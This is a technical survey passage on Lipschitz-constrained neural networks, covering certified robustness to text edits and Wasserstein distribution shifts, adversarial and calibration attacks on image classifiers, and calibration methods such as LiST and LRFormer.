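Earlier work in this direction mostly assumed a single head with the same weights in every layer, and found that the tokens tend to gather in a few clusters. In *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, Massucco, Del Grande and colleagues (2026) allow many heads and weights that change with depth. They keep the tokens on a sphere to represent normalisation, and measure movement with a modified distance that stays within a constant factor of W2. Softmax attention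 fits the gradient-flow description if V = QᵀK.

The final distribution provably depends continuously on the initial one, so a small change in the input cloud can't cause a sudden jump in the output. The stability estimate depends on the squared norms of the matrices QᵀK, averaged over the heads and summed over depth. Shrinking these matrices with depth and with the number of heads keeps that sum from growing as the network gets deeper. The estimate is of the Grönwall type, which generally means an exponential of an accumulated rate, so it proves stability but doesn't guarantee that the amplification is small.

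The tokens' long-term behaviour depends on how the weights change. In simulations on an ordinary sphere, the tokens settled into a stationary arrangement when the weights settled, but not when the weights kept oscillating. Trained transformers have different weights in each layer and a limited number of layers, so clustering results for fixed weights may not apply to them.

### How far this is from a certificate for text

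The bounds for attention concern small movements of token vectors, but text edits can't be made that small. Even replacing, inserting or deleting a single character can move a token vector a long way.

With 100 token vectors of length up to 15.5 and ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, the √n bound on the Lipschitz constant of just one self-attention layer is 8,333. Each output also has length at most 15.5, so no change to the input can move the 100 outputs by more than 310 in total Euclidean distance. The Lipschitz bound therefore adds information only if the input moves by less than 310/8,333, or about 0.04. Replacing one word with another would usually move its vector much farther than that.

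*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids the problem by defining the Lipschitz constant with respect to Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. For the network's inner layers, which handle sequences of vectors, it uses a related distance in which inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's norm, and replacing one vector with another adds the norm of their difference.

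Each layer of the LipsLev classifier has a Lipschitz constant. For the first layer, which assigns a vector to each character, the constant is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater. For a convolution, it is the sum of the norms of the matrices in the kernel. LipsLev divides each layer by its constant during training, so one edit can change the margin by at most 1. An input with a margin of 2.5 is therefore safe against any two edits.

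The tested networks have one convolutional layer and read texts character by character. The datasets cover news topics (AG-News), the sentiment of short film-review sentences (SST-2), fake news, and full film reviews (IMDB). The table shows the setting with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. Checking every possible edit gives the true robust accuracy at distance 1.

| Dataset | Accuracy | True robust accuracy, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
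|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

The fake-news figures come from only 50 texts, and the others from 1,000 each. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because a single character matters less in them. Certifying a text took about 2 to 14 milliseconds, while the exhaustive check took from about two seconds to more than 15 minutes. An AG-News text can have up to 85,686 variants at distance 1, and the number grows so fast with each further edit that checking them all at distance 2 was impractical.

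The constraint reduced accuracy. On SST-2, the same kind of network without the constraint reached 86% to 89% on validation data but had a certified accuracy of zero. With the constraint, accuracy was 63% to 67%, not far above the 56% from always giving the same answer.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending the method to transformers. First, most transformers group characters into tokens, so a method would need a Lipschitz constant for that step, where changing one character can change several tokens. Second, transformers that take single characters as input perform poorly on tasks of this kind. Third, attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and the known workarounds use distances between vectors and don't carry over easily to edits. Randomised smoothing can certify insertions and deletions without a Lipschitz constant for the network, but its guarantee is only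 probabilistic.

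## Guarantees against shifts within a Wasserstein ball

The photographs a classifier receives in use rarely follow exactly the same distribution as its training data, and nobody knows the new distribution in advance. But if the new distribution lies in the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the training distribution, meaning the Wasserstein distance between the two is at most ρ, a Lipschitz constant limits how much the classifier's average loss can increase.

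### The worst case over the ball

Let P be the distribution of the training data. The worst average loss over the ball is

R(ρ) = max over all Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of (average loss on Q).

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model that minimises R(ρ), whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on P. The usual set-up lets mass move between inputs but not between labels, so a shifted photograph of a cat is still labelled "cat".

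Duality gives a simple limit. If the loss, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant L for every label, its average changes by at most L · W1, so

R(ρ) ≤ average loss on P + L · ρ.

W2 is never smaller than W1, so every W2 ball lies inside the W1 ball of the same radius, and the bound holds for both.

For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. Its length is always below √2, so for a 1-Lipschitz network, the loss's Lipschitz constant L with respect to the input is at most √2. If the average loss is 0.30 on the training data, it is at most 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44 on any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1.

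### When the bound is exact

Gao (2020) proves in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the W1 bound is exact if the inputs are unbounded and the loss approaches its steepest slope infinitely far away. The loss log(1 + e⁻ˣ) meets this condition because its slope approaches −1 as x falls. Suppose all the data sit at x = 3, where the loss is 0.05, and the ball's radius ρ is 0.1, so the bound on the rise in average loss is also 0.1. Moving every point down by 0.1 raises the average loss by only 0.005. Moving one point in 1,000 down by 100 gives the same W1 distance but raises the average loss by 0.097. Moving one point in 100,000 down by 10,000 raises it by almost exactly 0.1.

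The worst distribution in a W1 ball can consist of ordinary data and a few extreme outliers. Pixel values between 0 and 1 rule out such outliers, so the bound L · ρ is usually too pessimistic for images. It is also too pessimistic when the loss is steep only in a narrow region. For example, a slope of 5 over a stretch of length 0.01 can add at most 0.05 to the loss, but with L = 5 and ρ = 0.1 the bound is 0.5.

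W2 balls behave differently because squaring the distances gives long moves more weight. Let G be the root-mean-square length of the loss gradient over the training data, and let h be the Lipschitz constant of that gradient. Gao shows that the worst-case rise over a W2 ball differs from G · ρ by at most h · ρ². In the example, G is 0.047 and h is 1/4, so the worst-case rise lies between 0.002 and 0.007. For small W2 shifts, the rise depends mainly on the typical slope at the data rather than the steepest slope anywhere. This result requires a Lipschitz gradient, which ReLU and MaxMin networks lack because their gradients jump.

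### Lipschitz penalties as robust training

Minimising the training loss plus L · ρ minimises an upper bound on R(ρ). *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) uses this to explain why Lipschitz penalties help. The weight of the penalty, which people otherwise choose by trial and error, is the radius ρ of the ball.

Cranko and colleagues' proof for deep networks splits the network before the last layer. If the hidden layers have Lipschitz constant K, they map every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the input distribution to one within K · ρ of the original feature distribution. The last layer and the cross-entropy together form a convex function of the features, and the worst case of a convex loss has an exact formula. Cranko and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of this function by the spectral norm of the last layer's matrix,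 but in Euclidean distance the bound needs an extra factor of √2. With two classes and the identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the slope comes arbitrarily close to √2.

They bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network by the product of its l layers' spectral norms, then replace that product with the average of the norms' l-th powers, which is never smaller. This gives a penalty close to the spectral regularisation already in use but loosens the bound further. For five layers with norms 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, the product is 2 and the average of the fifth powers is 7.2.

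One proposal is to keep every layer's constant below 1. This puts a fixed upper limit on the term L · ρ, so lowering the ordinary training loss is enough to lower the bound for every radius. Every 1-Lipschitz network in the earlier benchmarks therefore has such a guarantee, although none was trained for one.

The guarantee also covers adversarial examples. If an attack changes each input by at most ε, the perturbed distribution stays within the ball of radius ε, so the average loss under attack can't exceed R(ε).

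### A penalised problem for W2

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) was an early attempt to avoid the global constant. For deep networks, finding R(ρ) for an arbitrary radius is intractable. But for the W2 ball, duality gives

R(ρ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [λρ² + average over x of max over z of (ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖²)],

where ℓ is the loss. The inner maximum looks for a point z near the training input x with a high loss, and charges a price λ for the squared distance. The method fixes λ and leaves ρ open.

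A large penalty coefficient λ makes the search easy. If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant h, the loss can curve upwards at a rate of at most h, while the penalty curves downwards at a rate of 2λ. When 2λ exceeds h, the penalized loss curves downwards everywhere, so it has only one peak, which gradient ascent finds. Training then updates the weights on the points found, much as in adversarial training, but with a penalty on distance instead of a hard limit.

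Any fixed λ also gives a certificate, because the minimum over λ can't exceed the value at one λ. Take the loss log(1 + e⁻ˣ) again, with all the data at x = 1 and λ = 1. The best z is 0.85, and the penalised maximum is 0.333. So for every radius,

R(ρ) ≤ ρ² + 0.333.

At ρ = 0.15 this gives 0.356, which is the exact answer. The bound from the Lipschitz constant gives 0.463.

For a deep network, h is as hard to bound as L, and with ReLU activations h doesn't exist. If λ is too small, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum below the global one, so the result is an estimate and not a certificate. Cranko and colleagues also considered the certificate difficult to use in practice, and noted that the method relied on heuristics to choose its settings.

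### From loss to accuracy

A limit on the average loss gives little information about accuracy. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that worst-case loss and worst-case error always rank classifiers in the same order only if the loss takes just two values for each label, one for right answers and a higher one for wrong answers. The difference between the two values must also be the same for all labels. Cross-entropy does not meet these conditions.

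Accuracy and cross-entropy can rank two classifiers in opposite orders, even when one is always right and the other always wrong. If every input belongs to the first of three classes, a classifier that always gives the classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 is always right, with a loss of 0.92. One that always gives 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01 is always wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. Neither classifier's output depends on its input, so shifting the inputs doesn't change these results. Le and colleagues prove that at any radius a classifier with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one whose robust accuracy is close to zero. They found a milder case among trained CIFAR-10 networks, where one network had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than another under the same kind of attack.

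Accuracy over the ball has its own formula, which Le and colleagues credit to Ho-Nguyen and Wright. The attacker can move the data by a total of ρ for W1, or ρ² for W2. Pushing an image over the decision boundary uses up an amount equal to the image's share of the data times its distance to the boundary, or times the square of that distance for W2. The best attack therefore starts with the images closest to the boundary.

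A certified radius is a lower limit on that distance, so the benchmark scores of a 1-Lipschitz network are enough to work out a guarantee. The largest LipNeXt model has a CRA on CIFAR-10 of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at radii of 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. For a W1 ball of radius 0.1 around the test set, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The 18.3% of images without a correct certificate at the smallest radius count as lost at no cost.
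2. The next 13.1% cost at least 0.141 each, weighted by their share, which uses 0.018 of the budget.
3. The next 12.8% cost at least 0.282 each and use 0.036.
4. The remaining 0.045 buys another 10.7% at 0.424 each.

The network therefore keeps at least 45.1% accuracy on every distribution in the ball. The same calculation gives these guarantees:

| Radius ρ | Guaranteed accuracy, W1 ball | Guaranteed accuracy, W2 ball |
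|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.6% | 81.2% |
| 0.1 | 45.1% | 59.3% |

The W1 guarantee falls to zero at a radius of 0.29. More detailed data on the certified radii would raise all these figures, because the calculation treats each image as having the smallest radius in its group.

### Attacks with a shared budget

Without certificates, researchers have to rely on attacks. *Wasserstein Distributional Robustness of Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) derives such attacks from how fast R(ρ) grows near ρ = 0. For W2 and Euclidean distance, the best small attack moves each input along its loss gradient by a distance proportional to the gradient's length. If two images have gradients of length 3 and 1 and ρ is 0.1, they move by 0.134 and 0.045. The average loss rises by about 0.224, compared with 0.2 if both images move by 0.1.

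If every input has the same limit, applied to each pixel value separately, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that changes every value by the same amount. Bai and colleagues also bound accuracy, but their bounds are asymptotic. They become exact as the radius shrinks and are not strict certificates at a given radius.

Le and colleagues strengthened the attack by splitting it into two steps. They first look for a misclassified input close to each image by following the gradient of a rival class's logit minus the true class's logit, then using bisection to find where the predicted class changes. They then use a linear program to choose how much of each image's mass to move. On a CIFAR-10 network, the W2 attack by Bai and colleagues reduced accuracy to 46.7% when it moved each image's whole mass to a single point. Using the same attack to collect more candidate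 points and dividing the mass optimally reduced accuracy to 31.4%.

The table shows the lowest accuracy of one ResNet-18 per dataset under any of the tested attacks. Distance here is the largest change in any pixel value, with a radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | No attack | W∞ | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
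| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

The W∞ column shows the ordinary attack, which has the same limit for every image. A shared budget is far more damaging, because when an image needs a change of only 2/255, the attack can use the rest of that image's allowance on images that need more than 8/255. A network that does well on the standard robustness test may therefore have almost no robustness to distributions in the W1 ball of the same radius. Because these figures come from attacks, they are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

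### Transformers

For a transformer, the bound L · ρ requires tokens of limited size, because self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. How fast tokens grow with depth depends on where normalisation is applied. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Pre-LN, which normalises only what enters each block, with Peri-LN, which also normalises what the block adds to the skip connection. For Pre-LN with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, the paper's upper bound on the average size of the hidden values grows exponentially with depth, while for Peri-LN it grows only linearly. Both bounds apply to the size of the values for one input, so a guarantee over a Wasserstein ball also needs a bound on how far the values move when the input changes.

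Akman, Saldi and Yüksel (2026), in *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness*, treat a transformer's layers as steps in time and its weights as the controls. They represent each text as a distribution of tokens, so a dataset is a distribution of distributions. An adversary may replace the dataset with any other in a Wasserstein ball around it. Akman and colleagues prove that some set of weights is optimal against this adversary, and that robust solutions approach the ordinary ones as the ball shrinks.

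The result assumes that tokens and weights are bounded and that all texts have the same length. The training method is also unusual because it solves a discretised problem by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last layer. Any worst-case estimate made layer by layer also compounds the layers' constants, as the product bound does.

A third result concerns in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study a single attention layer without softmax that learns linear regression tasks. The ball contains distributions of tasks, not of texts. Over a W2 ball, they bound the rise in the average loss by

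C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ²/√N,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N. Here d is the number of inputs to the regression, m is the width of each attention head, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. According to this formula, a model with heads four times as wide tolerates a radius about twice as large.

On synthetic tasks, the tolerated radius grew with the width m as m^0.45, close to the predicted square root. But the paper's formula for the predictor's Lipschitz constant doesn't contain m, which makes it doubtful that width itself provides the robustness. For 21 language models with up to seven billion parameters, the paper reports only qualitative agreement. The title is therefore broader than the theorem, which doesn't cover softmax attention or networks with several layers.

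### Conformal prediction thresholds

Conformal prediction scores a model's error on each of K calibration examples, for instance by the distance between the prediction and the truth, and sets a threshold that a new example's score will stay below with a chosen probability. For a probability of 90% and K = 99, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The guarantee fails if new data follow a different distribution from the calibration examples.

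A Lipschitz constant determines how far to raise the threshold. If the score is an L-Lipschitz function of the data, a shift of ρ in the data moves the distribution of scores by at most L · ρ. For W∞, no score rises by more than L · ρ, so adding that amount to the threshold restores the guarantee. W1 limits only the average rise, so a few scores may rise by more. Suppose L · ρ is 0.01. At most 5% of the scores can rise by more than 0.2, since a larger share would push the average rise above 0.01. The 95% threshold plus 0.2 therefore covers at least 90% of new scores, apart from a small correction for the finite calibration set. With a 1-Lipschitz predictor and the distance between prediction and truth as the score, L is at most √2.

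In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a correction of this type to plan safe routes for a robot among other moving agents. They describe shifts with the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move a little and a small share to move arbitrarily far. To keep the correction small, they use a generative model to produce calibration data for the current conditions, such as traffic density, so the correction only has to cover the gap between generated and real data rather than the whole change in the environment. In a simulator, the planner met its guaranteed safety level under a range of shifts, while an earlier method with fixed calibration data violated the safety constraints more often.

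### Who chooses the radius

All these guarantees depend on the radius ρ, which the mathematics doesn't determine. One principled choice is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution, from which the training data are a sample. Gao explains that this takes a radius of order n^(−1/d) for n examples with d numbers each, if d is above 2. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, so adding more data would hardly shrink the ball.

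Gao's main theorem avoids this problem. Under suitable conditions, a radius of order 1/√n is enough for R(ρ) to bound the true average loss, up to an error of order 1/n, even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. For CIFAR-10, 1/√n is 0.0045. But this radius only accounts for the error from using a finite sample when the distribution stays the same. A new camera or a new hospital may cause a shift of any size. In practice people often choose ρ by cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the training data and so can't reveal a future shift either.

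Measuring the shift directly is hard for images. The W1 distance between two samples is at least the average distance from an image in one to its nearest neighbour in the other. Prach and Lampert's nearest-neighbour estimate for CIFAR-10 implies that two ordinary batches of photographs from the same camera would measure more than 1 apart, although the distance between their underlying distributions is zero.

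Real shifts also tend to be large in pixel distance. For example, if a new camera makes every value in a CIFAR-10 image brighter by 5 of 255 levels, which a person would hardly notice, each image moves by 0.0196 · √3,072, or about 1.09. This is nearly four times the radius at which the W1 guarantee for LipNeXt falls to zero. The bound on the cross-entropy of a 1-Lipschitz network rises by 1.54, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.30. The network may still classify the brighter images well, but the guarantee can't show that it does.

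A partial remedy, based on the argument by Cranko and colleagues, is to measure the shift at a hidden layer with fewer dimensions. Only the layers after that one then contribute to L, and samples give a better estimate of the distance. But the labels must still move with the features, and unlabelled data from the new camera isn't enough to confirm this.

### One image as a distribution of pixel mass

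Some work on "Wasserstein attacks" instead treats a single image as a distribution, with each pixel's brightness as its mass, and measures how far brightness has to move across the image. The ball then contains altered versions of one image rather than altered datasets.

The Wasserstein distance tracks small movements better than the Euclidean distance does. If a white 10×10-pixel square on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels change completely and the Euclidean distance is 4.5. If it moves by either 10 or 20 pixels, the Euclidean distance is 14.1, because the old and new squares no longer overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the brightness travels, so it is 1, 10 and 20 pixels for these three moves.

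Wong and colleagues introduced an attack based on Wasserstein distance in 2019. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) gave the first certified defence against it. The method describes a change to an image as flows of brightness between neighbouring pixels and applies randomised smoothing to those flows. Its certified radii were larger than those obtained by smoothing the pixel values and crudely converting the result to Wasserstein distance. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) corrected flaws in the original definition of the attack and developed stronger attacks and defences, but found that Wasserstein-robust models still failed against real-world image changes.

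## Calibration under a Lipschitz constraint

Because confidence depends on the gaps between logits, a small Lipschitz constant also limits how confident a classifier can be, even if all its answers are right.

### Why a tight constant lowers confidence

Take two inputs of opposite class at distance d, and suppose a network classifies both correctly with a margin of at least m. The first class's logit minus the second's is at least m at one input and at most −m at the other, so this gap changes by at least 2m. A network with Lipschitz constant L lets the gap change by at most √2 · L · d, which gives

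m ≤ L · d/√2.

With L = 1 and d = 2, the margins can't both exceed 1.41. For two classes, a margin of 1.41 means a confidence of about 80%. If the data consist of such pairs, a network that gets every input right is on average at most 80% confident, so it is underconfident by about 20 percentage points. With L = 32, the margins can reach 45, so the limit has no practical effect.

Because of the same limit, a 1-Lipschitz network can't bring its cross-entropy to zero, as Béthune and colleagues note. In this example, the average training loss can't fall below 0.22.

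Most CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away from any image of another class, and at that distance a two-class 1-Lipschitz network could classify both images correctly with 96% confidence. Trained networks are much less confident. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 that classified 63% of test images correctly, but its average confidence was only about 40%. They argue that where the true probabilities change sharply between nearby inputs, a network with a low Lipschitz constant can only learn a smoothed version of them.

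### Temperature scaling leaves the certificates unchanged

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number T after training. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but neither changes the order of the logits, so accuracy stays the same. The usual choice is the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. Chiron and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such T under mild conditions. One condition is that the network gets at least one held-out example wrong, because otherwise the loss would keep falling as T approached zero.

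As with any rescaling of the last layer, the margin m and the Lipschitz constant L change by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same:

(m/T) / (√2 · L/T) = m / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.7, a two-class network is 67% confident and has a radius of 0.49. Scaling with T = 0.5 doubles the margin to 1.4 and L to 2, so the confidence rises to 80% but the radius is still 0.49. Temperature scaling can therefore repair calibration without affecting robustness, but larger radii have to come from training.

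Attacks measure robustness less reliably here than certificates do. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested extremely confident film-review classifiers, whose apparent gain in robustness was two to three times that from adversarial training. Some of these classifiers differed from the original only in temperature, which never changes the predicted class, so their gain came from disrupting the attack's search.

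Because scale doesn't affect the radius, a network with a large constant can also have good certificates. In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) argue that too low a constant makes the decision boundary too smooth, which lowers both clean and certified accuracy. Their loss divides the logits by the network's constant, then multiplies them by a factor that depends on the desired margin. If the probability should rise from 0.001 at a distance of 0.15 on one side of the boundary to 0.999 at the same distance on the other, the factor is 46.

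On two interlocking crescents of points, a network trained with this loss classified every point correctly and robustly, while GloRo left some points too close to the boundary. The loss also beat the best certified accuracy at the time on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The gain presumably comes from the steeper loss, since a large constant doesn't help by itself.

### LiST: adjusting the constant during training

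Chiron and colleagues found that rescaling a trained network is not equivalent to training it with a different Lipschitz constant. Their 1-Lipschitz network was best calibrated when they multiplied its logits by about 1.85, which raises its Lipschitz bound to about 1.85. But among networks trained with fixed constants, the best calibrated had L of about 32. That network classified 87% of test images correctly, compared with 63% for the 1-Lipschitz network, and a more accurate network needs higher confidence to be calibrated.

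The right constant is hard to know in advance, so their method, Lipschitz scaling training (LiST), searches for it. The first phase repeats three steps:

1. Train for one epoch (one pass through the data) on 90% of the training images.
2. Find the best temperature T for the other 10%.
3. Replace L with L/T, dividing the change equally among the layers.

If a network with L = 40 is overconfident and needs T = 1.25, its next constant is 40/1.25 = 32. The network is underconfident at first, so L rises quickly. It later becomes overconfident, and L falls until T settles near 1. Starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final constants within 3% of each other. On CIFAR-10, L ended at 34.7, which allows each of the 18 layers to stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.22.

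The first phase ends when L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs. On CIFAR-10, this phase took about 2,200 epochs. The second phase fixes L, returns the held-out images to the training set and continues training for 100 epochs.

The table compares versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over three runs. Label smoothing and focal loss are changes to the training loss meant to reduce overconfidence. The attacks have Euclidean size 0.5, more than three times the radius in the last column.

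| Network | Clean accuracy | ECE | Accuracy under attack | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, cross-entropy | 93.0% | 0.047 | 0.3% | none |
| Unconstrained, label smoothing | 93.1% | 0.060 | 0.6% | none |
| Unconstrained, focal loss | 93.1% | 0.017 | 0.1% | none |
| Unconstrained, adversarial training | 87.0% | 0.077 | 61.9% | none |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 0.230 | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 0.135 | 51.8% | 62.1% |
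| L = 16 | 85.5% | 0.032 | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 0.016 | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.055 | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 0.008 | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 0.012 | 53.0% | 63.1% |

The networks with L up to 16 were underconfident, and those with L of 32 or more were overconfident. LiST had the lowest ECE, but only slightly lower than that of the network with L = 32. A second table in the paper gives an ECE of 0.013 and a CRA of 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) also shows that small calibration errors are hard to measure precisely. Its certified estimate needs about ten million samples to get within about 0.02 of the true error, while CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images.

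Chiron and colleagues tested LiST only on small images. On CIFAR-100, L ended at 25.0, with an accuracy of 57.3%, an ECE of 0.016 and a CRA of 10.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, L ended at 14.7, with an accuracy of 42.8%, an ECE of 0.021 and a CRA of 12.9%. Each of these results comes from a single run. Returning the held-out images in the second phase raised accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.52 points and the CRA by only 0.3 to 0.6 points across the three datasets.

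### Whether calibration picks out a special constant

Chiron and colleagues describe the calibrated constant as a principled operating point between accuracy and robustness. But that point depends heavily on the offset, which training subtracts from the true class's logit. Raising the offset from 0 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and raised the CRA by 29 points, and both networks were well calibrated. Calibration alone therefore doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for robustness, because someone still has to choose the offset. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge this, and say LiST reduces the number of settings to tune from two to one.

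Temperature scaling weakens the claim further, because it can improve the calibration of any network in the table without changing its accuracy or certificates. The network with L = 4 was slightly more accurate than LiST with an offset of 3 and only slightly less robust. Its ECE was much worse, but nearly all of the error was underconfidence, which a single temperature can largely correct. Chiron and colleagues deliberately tested every baseline without temperature scaling, so their results don't show that LiST is better than training with a fixed constant and applying temperature scaling afterwards.

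The calibrated point can also be far from the best available trade-off. LipNeXt reached 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a CRA of 73.2%, compared with 86.6% and 34.5% for LiST without an offset. LipNeXt is a much larger network, but its result shows that about 85% accuracy doesn't require such a low CRA.

The constant also depends on the data and the training method. With 1,000 training images instead of 50,000, L ended at 5.2. The proof that a calibrated constant exists assumes that the best T changes continuously with L, and that it is below 1 for small L and above 1 for large L. It must therefore equal 1 somewhere in between, possibly at several values of L. LiST's practical advantages are that it avoids a search over L and eventually uses all the training images.

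### LRFormer: bounded attention scores

An earlier method for transformers reduces overconfidence by changing the attention scores. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, replaced the usual product with

score = −α · ‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖² / (q · r),

where q is the Frobenius norm of the matrix of all the vectors Qxᵢ, r is the length of the longest token and α is a chosen factor. Doubling every token multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by four, so the scores stay the same. With ordinary attention, doubling the tokens quadruples the scores and can make the weights much more concentrated.

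The resulting model, LRFormer, reached 85.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.018 on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.9% and 0.025 for SNGP. On CIFAR-10, it reached 97.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.012, compared with 95.9% and 0.018. But the SNGP results came from an older paper that used a convolutional network, so the new attention scores may account for only part of the difference.

A comparison on CIFAR-100 with the same transformer and about 85% accuracy isolates their effect better. The ECE was 0.066 with ordinary attention, 0.048 with L2 attention, 0.028 with LipsFormer's cosine-based attention and 0.018 with LRFormer's. Ye and colleagues report each model's best test result during training, so all four figures are optimistic. The comparison also leaves out temperature scaling, which might have removed much of the gap.

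LRFormer doesn't provide useful certificates. Its bound on how fast the attention weights can change grows without limit as the tokens shrink towards zero, and the layers still contain LayerNorm, which has a large Lipschitz constant.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

Low ECE on ordinary test images doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the confidence without changing the predicted class. Such an attack is hard to notice if the operator monitors only accuracy. It matters wherever a system acts on confidence, for instance by sending medical images with low-confidence predictions to a doctor.

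Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested attacks that lower confidence, raise it or set it at random. Their strongest attack lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones. For a classifier with K classes and accuracy q, the ECE can then reach 1 − q/K, which happens when every right answer has a confidence of 1/K and every wrong answer has a confidence of 1.

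On CIFAR-100, the attack raised a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.052 to 0.606 without changing its accuracy of 88%. It needed no access to the network's weights and used a median of about 42 queries per image. For a vision transformer, the ECE rose from 0.064 to 0.616. Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it.

Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet-50's ECE on clean images to 0.034, but under attack it was 0.643. Adversarial training lowered the ECE under attack to 0.431 but reduced accuracy by nine points. The best defence on this network, which moves low confidences into a higher range, lowered it to 0.218. That defence relies on the classifier usually being right, and it makes it harder to tell when the classifier is truly uncertain.

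Confidence attacks also work on large photographs. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, raised a ResNet-50's ECE on ImageNet from 0.037 to 0.472 with an attack of size 2/255. For an adversarially trained version, the ECE rose from 0.090 to at most 0.135, so adversarial training improved calibration under attack but worsened it on clean images.

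*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) suggests why adversarial training helps. Uncertainty rises near the decision boundary, so training that keeps inputs from crossing the boundary also makes it harder to lower their confidence. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that adversarially trained networks are less overconfident even on clean images. In the LiST experiments, however, the adversarially trained network was more overconfident than the standard one.

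### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees about confidence

A Lipschitz constant also limits how far an attack can move the confidence. An input change of size r moves the gap between two logits by at most √2 · L · r, and the two-class softmax has a slope of at most 1/4. The confidence therefore changes by at most

(√2/4) · L · r ≈ 0.35 · L · r,

and the same limit holds for any number of classes. At r = 36/255, it is 5 percentage points for L = 1. If temperature scaling multiplies the logits by 1.85, the limit rises to 9 points. For LiST's constant of 34.7 the formula gives 173 points, so there is no guarantee at all. Temperature scaling thus leaves the guarantee for the predicted class unchanged but alters the one for confidence.

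Even a tight limit on how much each prediction's confidence can change doesn't limit the ECE much. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with 70% confidence and 70 are right, so its ECE is 0. An attacker lowers the confidence of the right answers to 67% and raises that of the wrong ones to 73%. If 70% is the boundary between two bins, the lower bin now has 100% accuracy and the upper bin has 0%. The ECE rises to 0.45, although each confidence changed by only 3 percentage points.

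Emde and colleagues therefore search for the worst way to distribute predictions among bins. They start from guarantees that each input's predicted class won't change and that its confidence will stay within a known range. They then use a mixed-integer program to choose the bin and confidence of every prediction at the same time. Their solver isn't guaranteed to find the worst case, so they call the result an approximate certificate.

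The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Its exact worst case comes from giving each right answer the lowest confidence in its range and each wrong answer the highest. Suppose a right answer has a confidence of 0.8, a wrong one has 0.6, and an attack can move each by up to 0.1. The score is 0.20 without an attack and at most 0.29 with one.

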